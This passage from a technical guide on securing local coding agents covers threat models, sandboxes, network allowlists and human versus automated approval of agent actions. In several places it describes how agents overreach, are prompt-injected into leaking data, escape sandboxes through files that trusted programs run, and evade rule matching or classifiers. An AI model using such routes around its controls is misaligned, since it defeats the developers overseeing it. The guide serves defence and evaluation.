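| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Hostile text or overreach |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on too much authority | Unsafe settings |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tools, models or servers from outside are malicious | Hostile code |
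| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Hostile text |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False material in memory steers later work | Hostile text, with delay |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges or alters messages between agents | Hostile text |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Any |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Convincing output leads a person to approve harm | Hostile text |
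| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | Overreach |

The list helps an assessor find routes they might not think of, especially those through memory and through persuasive explanations. It is less reliable for sorting causes, because some entries describe a way in and others describe what happens afterwards. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse, but AWS's account of stolen build access fits the supply-chain entry at least as well. A team that filed the case only under tool misuse might tighten the agent's permissions and leave its release process unchanged.

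None of the ten entries is specifically about accidental mistakes by an agent. Most of the definitions in the slides involve an attacker or a compromised component, and the Replit deletion appears under rogue agents. Cascading failures can start with an ordinary fault, but that entry concerns how harm spreads between agents. Someone could therefore work through all ten entries for a single agent on a laptop without asking what happens if it deletes the wrong folder.

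### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by closing the channel through which the data left. They cannot do this for users who combine tools from different sources, so he advises those users to avoid combining all three capabilities. A single tool can also provide all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone could file, access private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

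The agent on the example laptop has all three capabilities. It can read a production token, it takes in 50 outside documents a day, and it can contact any website from the shell. Someone without specialist knowledge can use the trifecta to spot that danger in a minute and find three places to intervene. The trifecta also fits the Antigravity demonstration exactly.

Cutting off the agent's network access breaks the trifecta, but a malicious ticket can still lead the agent to delete the repository, since destroying data doesn't require sending it anywhere. Private data can also leak when the trifecta is incomplete. When Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site, it had private data and a way to send it out, but Anthropic's account mentions no untrusted content. A deployer who had removed only untrusted content would have broken the trifecta and still faced a leak.

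SABER, one of the test collections that Wu and colleagues use, gives a rough idea of how much lies outside the trifecta. Of its 682 tasks, each with a specific harm, 170 (about a quarter) are in the categories for information leaks and outbound network traffic. The rest include tampering with code, destroying files and gaining unauthorised access. In 407 tasks (about 60%), the danger comes from the agent's mistakes or from an explicit but dangerous request, with no injected instructions. These proportions do not measure how often each harm happens in practice, because SABER's designers chose them.

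Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. "Change state" means altering anything, such as a file or a database record. Willison welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because the trifecta covers only data theft.

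The addition makes the rule demanding for a local agent. An agent that edits files always has property C, even without a network connection, so the deployer has to give up outside material, give up sensitive access, or supervise the agent. On the example laptop, that means filtering the 50 daily documents, removing the token and private code, or checking what the agent does.

Willison, posting on Hacker News as simonw, soon pointed out a gap in Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe". An agent with no access to private data can still do harm if a stranger's text controls what it changes. For example, it might wreck a public project that its user maintains.

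The other permitted combinations have limits too. Meta's example of an "internal coder" reads only filtered material but can access and change production systems with as little human intervention as possible. This agent satisfies the rule, but it could still delete a production database by mistake or shut down a colleague's training jobs. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not sufficient against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

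Both tests are therefore best used early, as a quick check for dangerous combinations. They do not check for hostile code that runs without the model's involvement, and they barely check for mistakes or overreach, so STRIDE and the list of five causes have to cover those.

### Writing down scope and assumptions

The chosen controls won't address every route on the finished lists. The threat model should disclose this, along with what the controls depend on.

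Wu and colleagues give a compact example. Their system, Caper, runs each proposed shell command in a container, records the effects, and has a model judge whether they fit the user's task. If the model judges that they don't, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. The threat model assumes that the user's request is benign, though perhaps ambiguous. It covers mistakes, overreach, hostile text and scripts that do more than their names suggest. The researchers state that they trust the approver, the snapshot-and-rollback mechanism and the container boundary.

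In security writing, trusting a component means depending on it, so the protection fails if the component does. A deployer can therefore use these three assumptions as a list of what to check. The approver is a model and can misjudge its input. Rollback can restore files but cannot recall data that has left the container, which is why Caper disables outbound network access. The container boundary depends on the software that isolates it. The scope matters as much, because Caper examines shell commands and its results do not cover harmful actions taken through an MCP server. Its results also would not apply to the example laptop, where commands run directly on the Mac with no container or rollback.

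Excluding a risk from a threat model can leave someone else to handle it. NVIDIA's guidance, for example, recommends controls such as egress limits and blocked writes to configuration files, but it excludes inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. That limit is reasonable for guidance on sandboxes, but a company that adopted the guidance as its whole threat model would leave its users responsible for noticing every plausible but wrong change, perhaps without telling them.

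A scope statement for the example laptop could read:

- **Covered:** Claude Code in Manual mode with the sandbox off, under the developer's account, with the hook and MCP servers in the inventory. All five causes are in scope.
- **Assumption about approval:** The developer reads each command before approving it. If this is false, hostile text, mistakes and overreach can all lead directly to damage. The team lead checks by reviewing a sample of sessions each month.
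- **Assumption about review:** The Git host requires a second person to approve every change to the main branch. If this is false, the agent can reach production with the SSH key. The repository's administrator checks the setting each quarter.
- **Assumption about added code:** The installed versions of the formatter and MCP servers are not malicious. If this is false, neither the approval prompt nor the model's training will help. The developer checks security notices before each update.
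- **Excluded:** Flaws in macOS itself, which the company's IT department handles, and errors in code that pass review, which the reviewer accepts responsibility for catching.

The statement lists each assumption with its consequence and the person who checks it, so a reader can see what to do if the assumption is wrong. It also shows that reviewing changes at the Git host does not prevent misuse of the cloud token, so the developer should either remove the token or add its misuse to the remaining risks.

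## Choosing how to isolate the agent

The threat model for the example laptop assumes that the developer reads each command before approving it. Isolation limits the damage when that assumption fails, because it restricts what a running program can do regardless of who approved it. The boundary can surround a single shell command, the whole agent, or a separate machine that holds little besides the agent's work. A wider boundary covers more components in the inventory, but it takes longer to set up and makes the laptop's own tools harder to use.

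### Per-command sandboxes

In a per-command sandbox, the harness has the operating system start each shell command with reduced permissions. Every program the command launches inherits those limits, as OpenAI explains in its account of Codex's Windows sandbox.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, a framework built into the operating system. The harness supplies a profile, a set of rules about files, network connections and other system features. The kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks any operation the profile forbids.

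On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap, a program that gives a process a restricted view of the computer. Bubblewrap can hide folders or make them read-only, and it can give the process a private network with no outside connection. Seccomp adds a filter on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp together by default. In Claude Code, as of October 2026, the seccomp filter was an optional extra that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. The filter is worth installing on a machine that runs Docker, because Docker's control socket is a Unix socket.

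Windows support differs more. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so users who want one must run the agent in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. Codex has two native Windows sandbox modes. The stronger one can use separate low-privilege accounts and firewall rules, while OpenAI describes the other as a fallback with weaker network isolation.

### Isolating the whole agent

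On the example laptop, a per-command sandbox would leave out the formatting hook and both MCP servers.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta package, applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire Claude Code process, including its hooks, file tools and local MCP servers. If the default settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, with the network blocked and only a few folders writable, so Anthropic warns users not to assume that their settings loaded just because it started without errors. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch, and does not cover repositories that the agent creates later.

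A container gives a group of programs its own files and network settings. Developers often use a dev container, which an editor such as Visual Studio Code manages, usually with the project folder mounted inside. Programs the agent starts in the container stay there, but they can use anything else in it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a dev container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's credentials. Containers also share a kernel with their host, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape.

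NVIDIA recommends running agents in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, because agents routinely run arbitrary code and so give an attacker a chance to target the kernel directly. gVisor, a middle option, handles system calls in a separate program but may protect less well than full virtualisation. NVIDIA considers the computing overhead of a virtual machine often modest compared with that of calling the model.

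With remote execution, the agent runs on a machine in a data centre and cannot reach the laptop's files. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and issues limited credentials for the session. Codex cloud starts with a setup phase that installs dependencies, with access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and runs the agent, offline by default. Removing the secrets protects them from a misled agent, but a malicious package that runs code during setup would have both the secrets and a network connection.

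None of these methods protects the project itself. Anthropic points out that an agent with any network access can leak data it can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can change the code in it.

### Why file and network limits need each other

An agent with unrestricted access to either files or the network can often get around limits on the other. With unrestricted network access, a misled agent can send out any file it can read, such as the SSH key on the example laptop. With unrestricted file access, it can change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, and that program can connect to any site. Anthropic makes both points in the Claude Code documentation and warns that an exception to one restriction can undo the other.

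Developers can easily exempt a command from the sandbox without realizing that this lets the agent escape it. Docker commands do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer may list them as commands to run outside it. Some Docker commands follow instructions in a project file that the agent can edit, so the agent can write instructions that run with the developer's full access. If a tool needs only one more folder or site, allowing access to it is safer than exempting the tool, because the tool stays inside the sandbox.

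### Documented defaults of Claude Code and Codex

The table compares the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex on a user's own machine. The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's documentation of 21 October 2026, which mentions version 2.1.285. The Codex column is based on OpenAI's account of the Windows sandbox and on documentation from May to July 2026, including OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
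|---|---|---|
| State after installation | Off | On in the default permissions mode |
| Components covered | Shell commands and their child processes | Local commands, their child processes and built-in file operations |
| Components left out | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and computer use |
| Readable files | Almost the whole disk, including credential files | Files almost anywhere |
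| Writable files | Workspace, a temporary folder for the user, folders the user has added | Workspace, including temporary folders such as `/tmp` |
| Network | No sites allowed at first; in Manual mode, a prompt for each new one | Off; commands that need it require approval |
| Protected paths inside writable folders | Claude Code's settings, hooks and skills; MCP settings; shell startup files; editor settings; Git hooks and configuration | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
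| If the sandbox cannot start | Runs commands without it | Tries a bundled helper on Linux and warns at startup; refuses commands whose limits it cannot enforce |
| Retrying outside the sandbox | The model may request it; in Manual mode the user decides, unless an allow rule matches | Requires approval |

The refusal in the Codex column comes from OpenAI's July documentation of permission profiles, a beta feature that replaces the older sandbox settings. The refusal should be checked separately on an installation that uses the older settings.

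Claude Code and Codex both let sandboxed commands read most of the disk by default, because compilers and other tools need files from many places. This may surprise anyone who expects a sandbox to keep private files out of reach. Claude Code users can block sandboxed commands from reading the home folder with the setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, or list individual credentials to withhold. Codex users can write a permission profile that denies access to the whole disk, then restores access to the workspace and the system files that common tools need.

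The riskier default is that Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed when the sandbox cannot start. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Code would show a warning and do this if a dependency was missing or the platform was unsupported. The October documentation describes the same fallback but does not mention the warning. The sandbox can fail to start on an ordinary computer, since Ubuntu 24.04's default security policy prevents bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs. A user who overlooks the warning may work for weeks without realising that commands are unsandboxed. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit instead.

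When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user normally sees an approval prompt for this retry, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt. With a common rule that allows any Python command, a script that the sandbox had just blocked could run again with full access. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns the retry off. Before version 2.1.285, a project's own settings could override the user's choice and turn it back on, so the version number belongs beside this setting in the inventory.

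The mode that bypasses permission prompts weakens the sandbox further. In that mode, Claude Code runs the retry without asking and, unless a strict allowlist is on, lets sandboxed commands contact any site the user has not specifically denied. Anthropic advises users to use this mode only inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

Anyone deploying Cursor, Gemini CLI or another local agent should fill in the same rows from the vendor's documentation for the installed version.

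### What a network allowlist misses

An allowlist names the sites that a command may contact. Claude Code enforces its list with a proxy, a relay program that runs on the same computer outside the sandbox and checks the hostname of each connection. Most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy does not decrypt it by default, so it relies on the hostname that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach an unlisted host through domain fronting, which disguises a connection to one site as a connection to another.

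A company can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic. Claude Code's own lists and network prompts no longer apply to that traffic, so the replacement has to do all the filtering.

Even when the hostname is genuine, it does not show whose account will receive the data. Github.com hosts the company's repository along with millions of others, so a command allowed to contact it may be able to upload files to a stranger's account. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that researchers found data could leave an NVIDIA agent sandbox through approved services such as GitHub and npm, a public package registry. An allowlist protects data best when the sites on it do not accept uploads from the public. For packages, a company can run its own download-only copy of the registry.

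DNS translates hostnames into numerical addresses. In a DNS rebinding attack, whoever controls a hostname changes its address after the name has passed a check, so that a name that looked public leads to a service on the laptop or the company's internal network. Codex looks up each name before allowing it and blocks names that resolve to private addresses. OpenAI states that this reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because preventing the attack fully would require keeping the connection to the address that passed the check. It advises anyone who expects hostile DNS to also limit outbound connections at a lower layer, which a firewall can do.

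Claude Code added a similar check in version 2.1.284. The proxy refuses to connect to an allowed hostname that resolves only to the computer's own addresses or a few special local ones. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the hostname resolved to.

Codex also has a network access setting that users could easily misread. Turning it on gives commands unrestricted outbound access, because the allowlist is a separate feature that was off by default in June 2026. A user who wants Codex to reach only one package registry needs to turn on both.

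### NVIDIA's nine controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a set of controls for agents that run commands. Three of them are mandatory in its view:

- **Block egress except to known-good destinations.** An open network lets an attacker copy out credentials and source code or control the machine remotely. NVIDIA also recommends limiting which DNS servers the sandbox can use, because lookups can themselves carry data out.
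- **Block writes outside the workspace.** Some files elsewhere run automatically, and changes to others can redirect sensitive data to an attacker.
- **Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.** These files can define hooks and MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA would let users change them only by hand, so that no approval prompt could authorise the agent to do it.

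The six further recommendations cover gaps that the mandatory controls leave:

- Block reads outside the workspace, because they help an attacker explore the computer and find secrets.
- Put the code editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox, since hooks and MCP startup scripts otherwise offer a way around it.
- Use a virtual machine, so that a kernel flaw inside the sandbox does not expose the host.
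- Ask the user each time an action would break a limit. An approval that the harness remembers can let a later attack through.
- Give the agent only the secrets that the current task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens, so that an attacker who controls the agent cannot use the rest.
- Delete and rebuild the sandbox regularly, because an old one accumulates credentials, code and downloaded packages.

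The list is sound, but NVIDIA designed it mainly to guard against prompt injection, so the developer still needs backups to recover from mistakes inside the workspace. Whether a control should be mandatory or recommended also depends on what the computer holds. On a laptop with a production token, blocking reads outside the workspace matters as much as blocking writes.

When enabled, Claude Code's sandbox comes close to meeting the three mandatory controls for shell commands, but it does not meet the recommendation on repeated approval. When a user answers "Yes" to a network prompt, Claude Code allows that site for the rest of the session. If the agent reads a malicious document an hour later, it can follow the document's instructions to contact that site without asking the user again.

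Claude Code has a masking option for secrets. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the real token, and the proxy inserts the token only into requests to sites the user has chosen. The command can use a service without holding the token. Masking depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, and on macOS it works for environment variables but not for files.

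Some evidence from practice supports the controls on egress and secrets. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) draws on six months of attacks by the same team, mostly on agents that people use through chat. Where egress was strictly limited, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They could still persuade agents to reveal credentials in the chat, which is a good reason to remove secrets even when the network is closed. NVIDIA gives no counts or success rates, and it lists its own sandbox among the options, so the article cannot show how much each control helps.

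### The 84% figure

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic does not give the number of users, the period measured or the kinds of task, and its engineers may not be typical users.

The figure counts interruptions, and a large drop is expected because Claude Code's auto-allow mode automatically approves most sandboxed commands, including those that change files in the workspace. The figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, how many harmful commands ran inside it without a prompt, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. More careful reading is the most plausible way fewer prompts would improve safety.

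A vendor that cited the 84% as a reduction in risk would therefore be misusing it. Anthropic's wording about protection has also become more cautious. The 2025 post said sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", while the October 2026 documentation says sandboxing "is not a complete isolation boundary".

### Files that outside programs trust

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, by Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, reports that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity could get past their sandboxes. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe. Pillar Security, where the three researchers work, published the findings in July 2026.

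In most of these cases the agent stayed within its permissions. The boundary between the workspace and other programs on the computer failed because programs such as editor extensions treated project files as if the user had written them. A few findings involved other weaknesses, including a sandbox profile that allowed everything it did not explicitly deny. Saltzer and Schroeder's half-century-old argument for denying access by default applies directly to that profile.

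According to Cohen and colleagues, Cursor fixed its flaws, two of them in version 3.0.0, and a flaw that Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI shared has also been fixed. OpenAI fixed another Codex flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for it. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it judged the flaws hard to exploit.

The researchers reproduced the flaws but did not measure how often real attacks succeed, and Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handover between programs. The fixes are stronger evidence that the problem was real. Claude Code is not among the four products, but that does not show it is immune. Its list of protected paths covers shell startup files, editor settings and Git hooks. The list cannot cover every build script and test, because a coding agent needs to edit them. The developer may later run those files outside the sandbox.

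An agent can affect any program that acts on the files it writes, so the safest arrangement is to keep those programs, such as editor extensions, build tools and tests, inside the same boundary as the agent. Files that leave the boundary need the same scrutiny as code from a stranger. A virtual machine adds little protection against this risk if it shares the project folder with the laptop and an editor on the laptop opens that folder.

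### Isolation for the example laptop

Turning on Claude Code's built-in sandbox would be the quickest improvement. If the developer also blocked reads of the home folder and disabled the unsandboxed retry, a shell command that the agent was misled into running could no longer read the production cloud token. But the formatting hook and the two MCP servers would keep the developer's full access, so a malicious update to any of them could still steal the token. On a Mac, pushing code over SSH also fails inside the sandbox even when the Git host is on the allowlist, which would tempt the developer to exempt Git commands from the sandbox.

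A virtual machine is the better choice here because the laptop can reach production and customer records. The developer could set it up like this:

1. Install Claude Code, the formatter, the build tools and the issue-tracker server in a Linux virtual machine, under an ordinary user account.
2. Copy the repository into the virtual machine and share no folders with the Mac.
3. Leave the SSH key and the cloud token on the Mac. The developer fetches the agent's commits, reviews them and pushes them by hand.
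4. Use a firewall outside the virtual machine to limit egress to the model provider, the issue tracker, a download-only package registry and the documentation sites the team uses.
5. Replace the everyday browser with a fresh one inside the virtual machine that is not signed in to any account.
6. Turn on Claude Code's sandbox inside the virtual machine as a second layer, with the retry disabled and `failIfUnavailable` set to true.
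7. Rebuild the virtual machine from a clean copy every week.

With this arrangement, the agent can open only sites on the firewall's list, so the developer will sometimes have to add a site or paste in the text. Somebody also has to maintain the list and test that the limits work. If that is too much work for a small team, the next best option is the built-in sandbox with the token removed from the laptop and both MCP servers uninstalled.

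An agent following a malicious ticket, or a poisoned formatter, cannot read the cloud token or the SSH key without escaping the virtual machine. The agent can still read the private repository and holds a tracker token, so it could paste source code into a ticket that outsiders can see. It can also delete work that the developer has not yet fetched, or write a harmful change that the reviewer misses.

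The developer also has to avoid running the agent's code on the Mac. A test suite that the agent has edited would run there with all of the developer's permissions, including access to the cloud token. Tests on unreviewed branches should therefore run inside the virtual machine, or in a build system that holds no production credentials.

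## Choosing who approves the agent's actions

Isolation leaves some decisions open. Even in the virtual machine proposed for the example laptop, the agent can delete work or paste private code into a ticket, and some jobs require it to go beyond the sandbox. There are four ways to settle whether such an action goes ahead:

| Who approves | What the decision rests on | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
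| A person | The approval prompt, plus what the person knows about the project and their own wishes | What a script will do when it runs, and any earlier steps the prompt leaves out |
| Stored rules | The text of the command or the name of the tool | The purpose of the command and its effects |
| An automated reviewer | The proposed action and selected parts of the session | Whatever the harness leaves out, and anything about the company that nobody has written down |
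| Nobody | Nothing | Everything, so only isolation limits the damage |

Products mix these arrangements. By default, Codex runs commands inside its sandbox without approval and sends requests to leave the sandbox to the user. Claude Code applies stored rules first, then passes most of the remaining actions to a person or an automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, as of 24 November 2026, new terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions in version 2.1.283 and later start in auto mode, which uses the automated reviewer. The example laptop uses Manual mode, which someone now has to select.

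### A person approves each action

A developer may know things that a reviewer model cannot work out from the session, such as that the database labelled "old" still serves one customer. But developers do not always pay attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

Neither figure alone measures carelessness. If 97 prompts in 100 are for harmless commands, an attentive user will approve those 97. Rejecting a plan is also milder than refusing a dangerous command. The option in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning", and people may choose it because they want a different design. The contrast still suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that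 repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Approval prompts often give people little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31.

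Asking a person to approve more actions can make their review less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and compares a control that sends a person five decisions a day with one that sends 500. The second appears to provide more oversight, but its reviewer is more likely to approve requests without reading them.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

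Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The artificial setting could have made the testers perform better or worse than they would in real use. Knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful, and obviously dangerous commands should be easier to catch than subtle ones. But the testers had none of their own code at risk, and paid participants may want to finish quickly. The substituted command was also unrelated to the work in progress, so a reviewer that compares each action with the user's request can catch it more easily than real overreach,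 which tends to look like sensible problem-solving.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it benefits when customers leave agents running for hours and it published the study in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The announcement includes neither the list of commands nor a full protocol, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Still, the gap is very large, and it is good evidence that people clicking through a long series of prompts miss most dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence about a developer carefully reading one request to change their own production system.

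People did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who approved each action, with only 18 prompts to answer, blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than participants who wrote standing rules. An automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than the standing rules, slightly less than individual approval did.

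In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people given a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. Half of the study's requests were unsafe, and judging them was the participants' only task. People seem to review better when decisions are few and danger is common, but developers ordinarily face many decisions, few of them dangerous.

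### Stored rules

A stored rule gives the same result every time and doesn't need the user's attention. In Claude Code, a deny rule applies in every permission mode, including the one that bypasses approval prompts.

Command rules are weak because they match text. For example, a user can write an ask rule, which forces an approval prompt, for every command that begins with `git push`. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that this rule does not match a push that Claude words differently. It also warned that a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of eight production coding agents, found that the command text a checker approves can differ from what the shell executes.

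Users also write rules that are far too broad, like the interpreter rules in Anthropic's June 2026 figures. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`.

Plain-language rules were a poor solution to this problem in Yan's study. Participants could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as deleting something or spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when prompted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 followed a person's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time.

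Rules therefore work best when the right decision doesn't depend on context. A deny rule suits a tool that the agent should never use, and an allow rule suits an exact command that is always harmless. In auto mode, a user can set `autoMode.classifyAllShell` to true, which suspends the allow rules for shell commands so that the reviewer checks nearly all of those commands.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

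As documented on 24 November 2026, an action in auto mode goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It ignores allow rules broad enough to run any program.
2. It lets read-only actions and edits inside the workspace go ahead, except for writes to protected paths such as `.git`. The first time Claude's file tools read outside the workspace, it asks the user.
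3. It sends almost everything else to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, most calls to MCP tools and the tasks that Claude delegates to other agents.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` file and most of the agent's tool calls. The harness removes Claude's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that when Claude proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier may therefore be unable to tell whether Claude found the job's name in a search or made it up.

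Anthropic's documentation describes this filtering for requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of its ordinary exchange with the model. An assessor should ask whether the same filtering applies to those reviews.

The classifier then checks the action against written rules. By default, it treats only the workspace and its already configured remote repositories as trusted, and all other destinations as external. Some rules, such as the one against sending secrets outside, apply whatever the user has said, but a clear request can override others. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history on the Git host, but "clean up the repo" does not.

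Auto mode has several known gaps. Edits inside the workspace normally skip the classifier, so a change that weakens a security check may get no review until somebody reads the code. The classifier treats a user's instruction such as "don't push" as a limit, but it can lose that instruction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

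When the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run at that point because there was no user to ask, but by November it refused the action and let Claude keep working. This change gives an unattended agent more chances to find another route, including one that the classifier wrongly allows.

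### How Codex's Auto-review decides

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of May 2026, auto-review replaces the user as approver only when Codex asks to cross the sandbox boundary. Examples include running a command that needs wider permissions, making a blocked network request, editing files outside the writable folders and visiting a new site in the browser. The user still decides on requests to control a desktop application.

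The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. It receives a compact transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. Because it reads tool outputs, it has evidence that Claude Code's classifier lacks, but hostile text in those outputs can also reach it.

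Auto-review assigns each request a risk level. Low- and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the turn. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

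In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and received no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied the rest. After the 7 denials, Codex found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

The quality of the sandbox therefore matters more for Codex than for Claude Code. If an agent tries to discard a developer's uncommitted work in the workspace and the sandbox permits the command, Codex's auto-review never receives it. In auto mode with the sandbox off, Claude Code first checks for uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier, which blocks such commands by default.

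### How often the automated reviewers miss

Anthropic published auto mode's error rates in March 2026, when its classifier worked in two stages. A quick filter erred towards blocking, and a slower stage rechecked whatever the filter had flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, from 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, from 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
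| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The bottom row shows what users got. The slower stage removed most of the false alarms but also let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is therefore partly the result of choosing fewer interruptions.

The 17% miss rate is also imprecise. It represents about nine missed actions out of 52, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The 10,000 harmless calls also came from Anthropic's own staff, so a company with unfamiliar internal systems may see more false alarms.

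In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user might have said "clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It wrote that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

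Later testing on different material produced a lower figure. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it with others that Anthropic had never received. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

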